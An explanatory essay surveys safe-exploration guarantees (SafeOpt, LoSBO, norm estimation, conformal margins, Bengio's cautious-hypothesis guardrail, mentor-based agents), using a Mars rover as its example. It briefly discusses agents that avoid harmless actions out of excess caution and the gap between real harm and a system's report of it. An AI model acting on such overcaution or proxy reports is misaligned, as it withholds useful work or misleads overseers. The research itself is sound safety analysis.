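SafeMDP extends SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine's settings without trying any whose performance would fall below a threshold. SafeOpt uses the same kind of interval but has no return requirement, because the user can choose any setting at any time. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the guarantee holds in practice.

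They use a tighter version of the bound. With probability at least 1 − η, the unknown function f satisfies

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and every time } t,$$

$$\beta_t=\|f\|_k+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\tfrac1\eta\det\big(I+\tfrac1\lambda K_t\big)\Big)}.$$

This β multiplies σ directly, whereas SafeMDP multiplies σ by the square root of its β. R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, I is the identity matrix, and K_t contains the similarities between the inputs measured so far. Given R, a computer can evaluate everything except ‖f‖, which is a property of the unknown function.

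‖f‖ is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It measures how irregular the function is by the standards of the kernel k, the formula that tells the Gaussian process how similar to expect f to be at two inputs. If we build f by adding up bumps of the kernel's shape, centred at points xᵢ with weights aᵢ, then

$$\|f\|_k^2=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,a_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

For example, a function that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another has a norm of at least 2 if the kernel gives the two points a similarity of 0.5. If the similarity is 0.99, the norm is at least 14, because the function changes sharply between points that are nearly identical under the kernel. A function that equals +1 at both points can have a norm of about 1.

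The designer has to choose a limit B on this norm before the first measurement, and the bound then covers every function with a norm up to B. The guarantee therefore still depends on something like a belief, because the designer has to know which functions are possible, though not how probable each one is. The units of B also depend on the kernel.

A correct Gaussian-process prior doesn't make the limit small, either. The area in the SafeMDP experiment has 8,400 squares. If their heights were drawn from the rover's own prior, the norm would typically be about √8,400, or 92. The rover would then need intervals of more than 92 standard deviations to use this bound.

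Measurements can show that the norm is at least a certain size, but they can't provide an upper limit, because the function could always have a spike between two measured points. Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical expressions for the norm and conclude that none currently turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical limit.

To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants replaced the proven β with a heuristic, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The theorem doesn't apply to such a constant. In a short account of the same results, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest that implementers use heuristics because the original bound has large numerical constants and a later one can be hard to evaluate.

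### How often the shortcuts fail

Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often the true function leaves intervals with β = 2. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each. The Gaussian process had the correct kernel. On average, the function left its intervals somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. That spread is close to the largest possible for this average, so most functions must have left their intervals either nearly always or hardly ever. (According to the paper, the measurements covered inputs from 0 to 1 and the check covered −2 to 2. Unless this is a misprint, many of the failures may have been in places without data.)

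A function that leaves its interval doesn't necessarily cause an accident, so they also ran the whole algorithm. They again used 100 functions with a norm of 10 and made 10,000 runs on each, with 20 measurements per run. A run failed if the algorithm tried any input below the safety threshold. Where they used the proven bound, they set η to 0.01:

| Intervals | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
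|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Proven bound, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Proven bound, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Proven bound, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is how far the chosen input was above the threshold, as a share of the best possible.

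With the norm limit of 2.5, the average failure rate is 0.86%, which is below the permitted 1%. But the theorem guarantees a rate of at most 1% for each function separately, and the worst function failed more than 13 times as often. Similarly, the loss rate at the ledges was low overall but much higher at ledges without a ramp.

The correct limit prevented every failure in a million runs, but it also kept 30% of runs from starting. A limit twice as high kept 68% from starting, so a designer who doesn't know the norm can't simply set a very high limit.

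The kernel can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a length scale four times too long, which assumes a smoother function, unsafe runs occurred again. The exact rate is unclear because the paper gives 12.57% for all runs but 943 in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function, and an average can't exceed the worst case.

All these functions are synthetic, so although the experiments show how much damage a wrong limit can do, they can't show how often engineers choose one that is too low.

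### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose to remove the Gaussian process from the safety calculation. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a value y at x′, it adds an input x to the safe set if

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h.$$

The proof is that the true value at x′ is at least y − E, and the function can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x′ and x, so its value at x is at least h. The Gaussian process now only helps choose which safe input to try next, so if it is badly wrong, the search may be slow but will remain safe.

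If L and E are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty for every trial in every run. In the experiments, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than any row in the table. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the absence of unsafe runs confirms the proof but doesn't show what happens when an engineer has to guess L.

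Fiedler and colleagues (2025) note that an engineer can sometimes get the Lipschitz constant L from physics or a detailed simulation. A limit on steepness is also easier to understand than an RKHS norm. But Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that L and the noise limit are usually unknown as well. Estimating L during the run does not solve the problem for a system that must be safe from the start, because the measurements used for the estimate must also be safe.

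Choosing L for a rover can be difficult. Suppose the ground must have a strength of at least 10 units, and the rover measures 14 with an error of at most 1. If strength changes by at most 0.5 units per metre, everything within 6 metres is safe. At the edge of a thin crust, though, strength might change by 50 units per metre, and with that L the safe distance is 6 centimetres. The lower L lets the rover drive, but it is wrong at the edge of the crust, where the ground is dangerous.

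LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search will eventually explore everything it safely can. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the Gaussian-process bound and try to estimate the norm. Their 2024 method generates functions that match the measurements up to noise and vary randomly elsewhere, then computes the norm of each. The estimate must be at least the average of these norms plus a margin that accounts for the finite number of functions. A neural network provides a first guess, which the method raises if it is below this level.

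The margin follows from Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 simulated functions whose norms span a range of 10 and a permitted error of 5%, the margin is about 0.43. More simulations would shrink it. But the proof also assumes that the expected norm of the random functions is at least the norm of the true function. More simulations can't make that true, since the expected norm depends on how the designer generates the functions, including the limits on their random weights.

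Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the average with a value near the top of the simulated norms. They now assume that the true and simulated norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, 93 simulated functions are enough for 95% confidence that the estimate has a 95% probability of being high enough. The confidence level allows for an unlucky set of simulated functions, and the probability refers to the draw of the true function.

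That second probability makes the guarantee belief-relative again. It averages over the functions that the designer's generator produces, but the agent faces only one function. If all the simulated norms are between 2 and 5 and the true norm is 10, the simulations will give an estimate of at most 5. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, setting the norm limit to 2.5 for functions with a norm of 10 led to unsafe trials in up to 13% of runs.

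Both methods also estimate separate norms for smaller regions, because a function may be smooth where the agent is exploring and irregular elsewhere. Tokmak and colleagues point out that irregularity is especially likely in unsafe regions. A local norm lets the agent explore faster, but a rover at the edge of a safe region needs to know about the ground just beyond it. Tokmak and colleagues applied the 2025 method to robot simulators and a real inverted pendulum, where an experimenter can reset the equipment after a mistake.

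### Adjusting the margin after each error

Online conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the function by correcting its intervals as it goes. In a simple version, the agent keeps a safety margin m. After each prediction, it checks whether the outcome was outside the interval. If it was, the agent increases the margin by g(1 − a), where a is the permitted share of errors and g is a step size. If it wasn't, the agent reduces the margin by ga. Adding up these changes over N predictions gives

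$$\text{share of errors}=a+\frac{m_{N+1}-m_1}{g\,N}.$$

If a sufficiently large margin always prevents errors, m can't grow without limit. In the long run, the last term is then at most 0, so the share of errors is at most a. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the ground changes or the model is poor.

However, the guarantee limits only the number of errors along a single run, not how serious they are. With a = 0.02, it permits about 20 errors in 1,000 predictions, plus a few more while the margin adjusts. A rover can use this method to predict wheel slip, because most errors only delay it a little and the true slip soon becomes known. The method is unsuitable for predicting traps, because it corrects for an error by widening the next interval, which doesn't help a rover that is already trapped.

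### Error bars on a learned model of movement

When a robot doesn't know how it will move, it can put intervals on its predicted next state. Safety proofs such as the one in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* assume that the true dynamics lie within these intervals at every state and action at once, with probability at least 1 − η. Researchers often call such a model "well-calibrated", although calibration on average is not enough. If 98% intervals are correct on 98% of a grid of 8,400 squares, they are wrong on 168 squares, and one of those may be on the robot's way back.

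If the condition does hold, the planner can track every position the intervals allow and approve a route only if every possible path leads home. The range of positions can grow quickly. If each step adds an error of up to 5 cm and existing errors grow by 10% per step, the rover could be up to 2.9 metres from its predicted position after 20 steps. The planner then needs a safe corridor almost 6 metres wide, unless the rover measures its position on the way and corrects its course.

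For a Gaussian process, the condition holds if the limit on the norm is correct, but the difficulties described above still apply. No comparable theorem gives the multiplier β for a neural network, and Singh's audit found that the error bars were far too narrow even for predictions one step ahead.

A run without accidents is weak evidence that the confidence intervals contain the true values, because a robot with wrong intervals can stay safe if it never relies on them near a hazard. In a simulator, the experimenter knows the true dynamics and can check the intervals directly, as Fiedler and colleagues did for functions of one variable. For a return guarantee, the check should cover the whole return route, including parts the robot has not yet visited.

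## Acting on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

A Bayesian agent can also get a guarantee for the true environment by acting on whichever still-plausible hypothesis predicts the most harm, instead of averaging over all its hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging is like taking a vote, so the majority can overrule the expert who is right. If the committee always adopts the highest risk estimate of any member, it never underestimates the true risk.

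It is hard to decide which hypotheses are plausible enough to include. Given enough hypotheses, every action will lead to disaster under at least one of them, and an agent that guards against all of them can't do anything.

### Which hypotheses to keep

Bengio and colleagues order the hypotheses M₁, M₂, … from the highest posterior weight to the lowest, and keep Mₙ if

$$\beta(M_n)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m=1}^{n}\beta(M_m).$$

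The sum is the weight accumulated so far, including Mₙ's own, and the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. The agent then uses the highest probability of harm under any remaining hypothesis. For a rover, harm can mean losing the way back, so the probability of harm under M is f(M).

Suppose the rover has three hypotheses about a descent:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Share of the weight so far | Probability of failing to return |
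|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ramp | 0.90 | 100% | 0 |
| Loose ramp | 0.08 | 8.2% | 0.05 |
| No ramp | 0.02 | 2% | 1 |

The average probability of failure is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.024, so a planner with δ = 0.03 accepts the descent. With α = 0.01, the cautious rule keeps all three hypotheses and gives a risk of 1. With α = 0.05, it drops "no ramp" and gives a risk of 0.05. With α = 0.1, it keeps only the firm ramp and gives a risk of 0, which is lower than the average of 0.024. The rule is therefore cautious only if α is small.

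Bengio and colleagues prove that if the true environment has prior weight w₀ and α is less than ηw₀, then with probability at least 1 − η the reported risk is at least the true risk for every action at every time. The proof uses the earlier result that, with this probability, the posterior weight of the true environment never falls below ηw₀. The accumulated weight is never more than 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α, including the true one, stays in the set.

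If there is no ramp, and this hypothesis had a prior weight of 0.02, then η = 0.05 requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Setting α = 0.01 kept the right hypothesis in the example, but with η = 0.05 this is guaranteed only when the true environment has a prior weight above 0.2.

Bengio and colleagues also give a version without α, for independent observations. It uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. The products in the example are 0, 0.004 and 0.02, so this version also reports a risk of 1. They prove that its estimate is at least the true risk after enough observations, but they don't prove how many are needed. The proof also doesn't cover a rover, because a rover's observations aren't independent.

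### Compared with a stricter average

When the truth had a prior weight of 0.01, operators who averaged risk over the hypotheses had to set δ = 0.00005 to keep the true risk below 10%. That ruled out the sandy ramp, where every climb has a known 2% risk. The cautious rule gives the same guarantee with α just below 0.0005 and leaves the limit on risk at 10%. If every hypothesis in the set describes a sandy ramp, the highest risk in the set is 2%, so the rover may climb.

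At the original ledge, the rule keeps the rover on the plateau after one streak, as a confidence set does. "No ramp" has a prior weight of 0.125, so η = 0.05 requires α below 0.00625, and the posterior weight of 0.02 is well above that limit. A second, independent clue as informative as the streak would lower the posterior weight to about 0.003, and with α = 0.006 the rule would then drop the hypothesis and allow the descent. At a ledge without a ramp, both clues would appear only 1% of the time, however common ramps are.

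However, the rule can fail badly when a belief spreads its weight across many detailed environments. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown squares, each with an independent 1% chance of being a trap. The most probable environment has no traps, and each environment with exactly one trap is 1/99 as probable. With α = 0.001, the rule keeps the environment with no traps and 901 of those with one trap. It excludes the other 99, which are just as probable, because the accumulated weight is too large by the time it reaches them.

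The rule therefore assigns zero risk to a route that crosses only the 99 squares whose possible traps it has dropped from consideration. Under the rover's belief, such a route has a 63% chance of hitting a trap, and a planner that averaged over that belief would reject it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which would need a far smaller α because each environment has such a small prior weight. Bengio and colleagues list a related open problem. A complete theory of the environment is usually too large to work with, so they want bounds that need only partial explanations of what could go wrong.

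### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown average rewards. There are ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of features it has that are on a hidden list. Each reward is this average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

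If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. The probability falls to 10% when the arm's average is about 1.3 below the threshold.

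The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible lists, and the experimenters draw the true list in the same way, so the prior is correct. In each of up to 25 steps, a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of exploding exceeds a limit. If it blocks every arm, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues compared three main ways to estimate the risk, over 10,000 episodes:

| Estimate | Explosions | Reward |
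|---|---|---|
| True probability | Almost none with a strict limit, many with a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the belief's average when the limit is loose |
| Average over the belief | None with a strict limit, frequent with a looser one | Generally lower than with the true probability when the limit is loose |
| Cautious rule, α near 0 | Few, even with a looser limit | Low, because the guardrail blocks almost every arm |
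| Cautious rule, α near 1 | Frequent, because the guardrail rarely blocks anything | Higher up to a point, then lower as early explosions cut episodes short |

The cautious rule performed much like the average at intermediate values of α. In some settings it had more explosions and less reward, and in others it had fewer explosions and more reward.

With a limit of 10%, explosions still happened even when the agent knew the probabilities perfectly, because the limit applies to each step separately. If every action had a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion during a 25-step episode would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Keeping the risk for the whole episode at 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per step. Risk accumulates in the same way for a rover that checks each drive separately.

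The experiment gives no reason to prefer the cautious rule to averaging, but it also doesn't test the situation where the rule should help most. Averaging is already calibrated when the prior is correct, so a prior that made explosions look too rare would have been a more useful test. For η = 0.05, the proof would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the guardrail was extremely conservative at the low end of the α range.

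In a separate test without guardrails or explosions, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the cautious estimate exceeded the true risk. The theorem gives no guarantee here once α exceeds about 0.001, yet at larger values the estimate still exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The less dangerous arms raised the overall frequency, so an operator who looked only at that figure would miss the problem.

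### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A guardrail can stop a dangerous action, but an agent that may not try anything new can't learn which new actions are safe. Cohen and Hutter address this by giving their pessimistic agent a mentor, who can choose actions for it.

The agent considers just enough of the most probable hypotheses to cover a fixed share, c, of its belief. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these environments. In the three-hypothesis example, c = 0.95 keeps the first two hypotheses and c = 0.99 keeps all three. If c = 1 − α, this set contains every hypothesis that the rule of Bengio and colleagues keeps, and it may contain many more. With the 1,000 squares, their rule leaves out most of the belief, while this set would need more than 10³² environments to cover 95% of it.

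Before each action, the agent decides whether to ask the mentor to act instead. It draws one environment and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that environment. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if the worst case is zero reward whatever the agent does.

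Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before, such as the rover driving over a ledge. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-c}{u\,w_0},$$

the agent never causes the event for the first time. Either the mentor does, or it never happens. Here w₀ is again the prior weight of the true environment. The number u is the prior weight of an imaginary "twin" environment, divided by w₀.

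The twin behaves exactly like the true environment until the event happens, and after that its reward is zero forever. Until then, the two environments predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays at u. The true environment's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior value, so the twin's weight is too. With c close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays in the agent's set, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent has to choose another plan or ask the mentor. This works even if the designers never thought of the event, because the agent's hypotheses already include the twin.

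The theorem has several conditions:

- The true environment is among the agent's countable set of hypotheses and has positive prior weight.
- The set also contains the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and by requiring that a program can recognize the event within slightly tighter limits.
- The true reward never falls below some fixed positive amount.
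- The share c is close enough to 1 for the event in question.

The last condition is hard to meet. If w₀ is 0.01 and u is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires c to be 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter argue that w₀ is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor can act alone for a while and the agent can then use the resulting posterior as its prior. That helps only if the mentor also demonstrates the climb, since observations of driving on the plateau may not distinguish the hypotheses.

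Precedents can also be too broad. Once the mentor has driven the rover down one ledge, "driving over a ledge" is no longer unprecedented, so under that description the theorem doesn't protect the rover at the next ledge. "Driving over a ledge without a ramp" may still be unprecedented, but a program can detect it only if it contains a list of such ledges or a rule for finding them. Under a prior that favours short programs, this longer program makes u smaller, so c has to be even closer to 1.

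The mentor lets the agent be this cautious without giving up all reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's would, while the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, one action always earns 1 and the other ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter don't bound how long this takes or how many questions the agent asks first.

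### Learning about traps from an adviser

Kosoy makes stronger assumptions and does get such bounds. The agent considers a finite number N of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis consists of an MDP and a description of how an adviser behaves in it. Under every hypothesis, the adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in each state it takes one of the best long-term actions with probability above some number ε.

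The agent regularly draws one hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action. If so, the action might lead into a trap, and the agent lets the adviser act instead. After each observation, the agent discards hypotheses whose posterior weight falls below a cutoff ζ. Without the cutoff, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could still make the agent defer to the adviser.

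At the ledge, the rover can learn things from the adviser's behaviour that it couldn't safely find out by itself. If the adviser drives down, there must be a ramp, because the adviser would otherwise have stayed on the plateau. If the adviser stays, the rover learns less. For example, if the adviser would drive down 10% of the time when there is a ramp, forty refusals in a row would lower the rover's belief in a ramp from 98% to about 42%.

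A lower cutoff makes it less likely that the agent discards the truth, but it has to ask more often. Starting from equal belief in each hypothesis, the chance of discarding the truth is at most ζ(N − 1). The expected number of questions is at most about

$$\frac{\ln N}{\zeta\,\varepsilon},$$

up to a constant factor. The numerator is the agent's initial uncertainty, and the denominator is roughly the least information it can expect from a question. With 100 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.0001, the agent has at most about a 1% chance of discarding the truth, but the bound allows about 460,000 questions. A rover whose operators answer after a delay of many minutes could not ask nearly that many. This is only an upper limit, and one good answer can sometimes settle the matter, as it does at the ledge.

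The bounds look better over long periods. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, Kosoy's bound on the total lost reward grows by a factor of only eight, and the number of questions doubles. But Kosoy defines traps by lost reward, so the bound protects a way home only if the rover would lose a great deal of reward without it.

### What the mentor has to know

Both methods move part of the problem from the agent to the mentor. Kosoy argues that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can accomplish, and that consulting them is often easier than writing down everything they know. This is convincing for driving on a familiar road, but less so for exploring ground on Mars that nobody has driven on before.

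The human drivers of Opportunity and Spirit were the most experienced mentors available, yet they planned the drives that ended at Purgatory and Troy. These cases are consistent with Cohen and Hutter's theorem, which does not cover events that the mentor causes. In Kosoy's setting, the drives would violate the assumption that the adviser never enters a trap. An adviser who mistakenly drove over a ledge without a ramp would also make the rover certain that the ledge had a ramp, at least until it tried to climb.

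A mentor doesn't need to be able to explain which actions are dangerous, though. Cohen and Hutter point out that people who watch an agent and step in when necessary may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they might never carry out that sequence themselves. An operator who always drives around certain ripples out of habit could protect the rover without knowing they are soft.

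### When the truth has little or no weight

All three methods require the prior to give the true hypothesis positive weight. If every hypothesis in the agent's belief has a firm floor, so does the most cautious one, and none of these methods would detect a crust over dust.

Being cautious about the wrong hypotheses can still help, but not reliably. The rover in the earlier example believes each climb succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time, when the true rate is 50%. While both hypotheses are in the set, the cautious rule gives an 80% risk of failure, which is higher than the true risk. But with α = 0.001, six more successes than failures are enough to drop the pessimistic hypothesis. After 100 climbs, the rule gives a risk of only 20% in about 31% of cases, although half of all climbs fail.

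Designers can avoid leaving out the true environment by including a huge number of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every environment a computer program can simulate, which makes it a very mild assumption that the true one is among them. But each environment then has very little prior weight. Suppose the prior halves the weight for every extra bit of program length, and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe. With η = 0.05, α has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³².

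Almost no hypothesis leaves such a set. Suppose a hypothesis matches the true one except that under it one untried action leads into a trap, and that it takes 20 extra bits to describe. Its weight stays at about a millionth of the true hypothesis's weight until somebody tries the action. Once the true hypothesis has most of the agent's belief, a millionth of its weight is far above α, so the trap hypothesis stays in the set and the agent may never try the action itself.

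Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They note that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions however much data the agent collects, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. In this example, a single demonstration of the action would refute the false hypothesis that it is harmful.

### Approximation and later work

Finding the most cautious plausible hypothesis is also difficult in practice. The bandit has only 1,024 hypotheses, so a computer can check them all. Larger systems have to approximate the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues write that approximating the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder still. For example, an agent might draw hypotheses at random from its posterior and use the most cautious one it finds. The agent would need about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding a hypothesis with a weight of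 0.001.

One proposal is to train neural networks to estimate the posterior and search for cautious hypotheses, but it isn't clear how to correct for the networks' errors. An agent that proposes many actions might find one whose risk the network underestimates, much as a planner's search favours routes wrongly judged safe.

Another open problem is how to define harm. This is easier for a rover than for most AI systems, because "the rover cannot get home" is fairly precise. But one hypothesis might predict whether the rover can get home, and another whether its software reports that it can. As long as the software works, the data fit both equally well. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α is likely to keep both hypotheses, so the agent could avoid an action that would make the software's report wrong, provided the first hypothesis counts this as harm.

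*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) studies approximation in a much more ambitious system, a proposed neural network that estimates the Bayesian probability of statements in ordinary language. The network can serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount.

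This guardrail averages over hypotheses using the whole posterior, rather than using the most cautious one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that their safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the true environment. They also assume that the system's possible models include a correct one, and leave open whether the data are enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

The main theorem of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous network. They group possible networks by training loss, which measures how far a network's predictions are from the posterior. The probability is at most the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. If the share is one in a million and the factor is 1,000, the probability is at most 0.1%.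 They argue that both the share and the factor should be small, but they do not measure either.

The argument applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. It explicitly excludes honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, but a single such mistake can leave a rover unable to return home.
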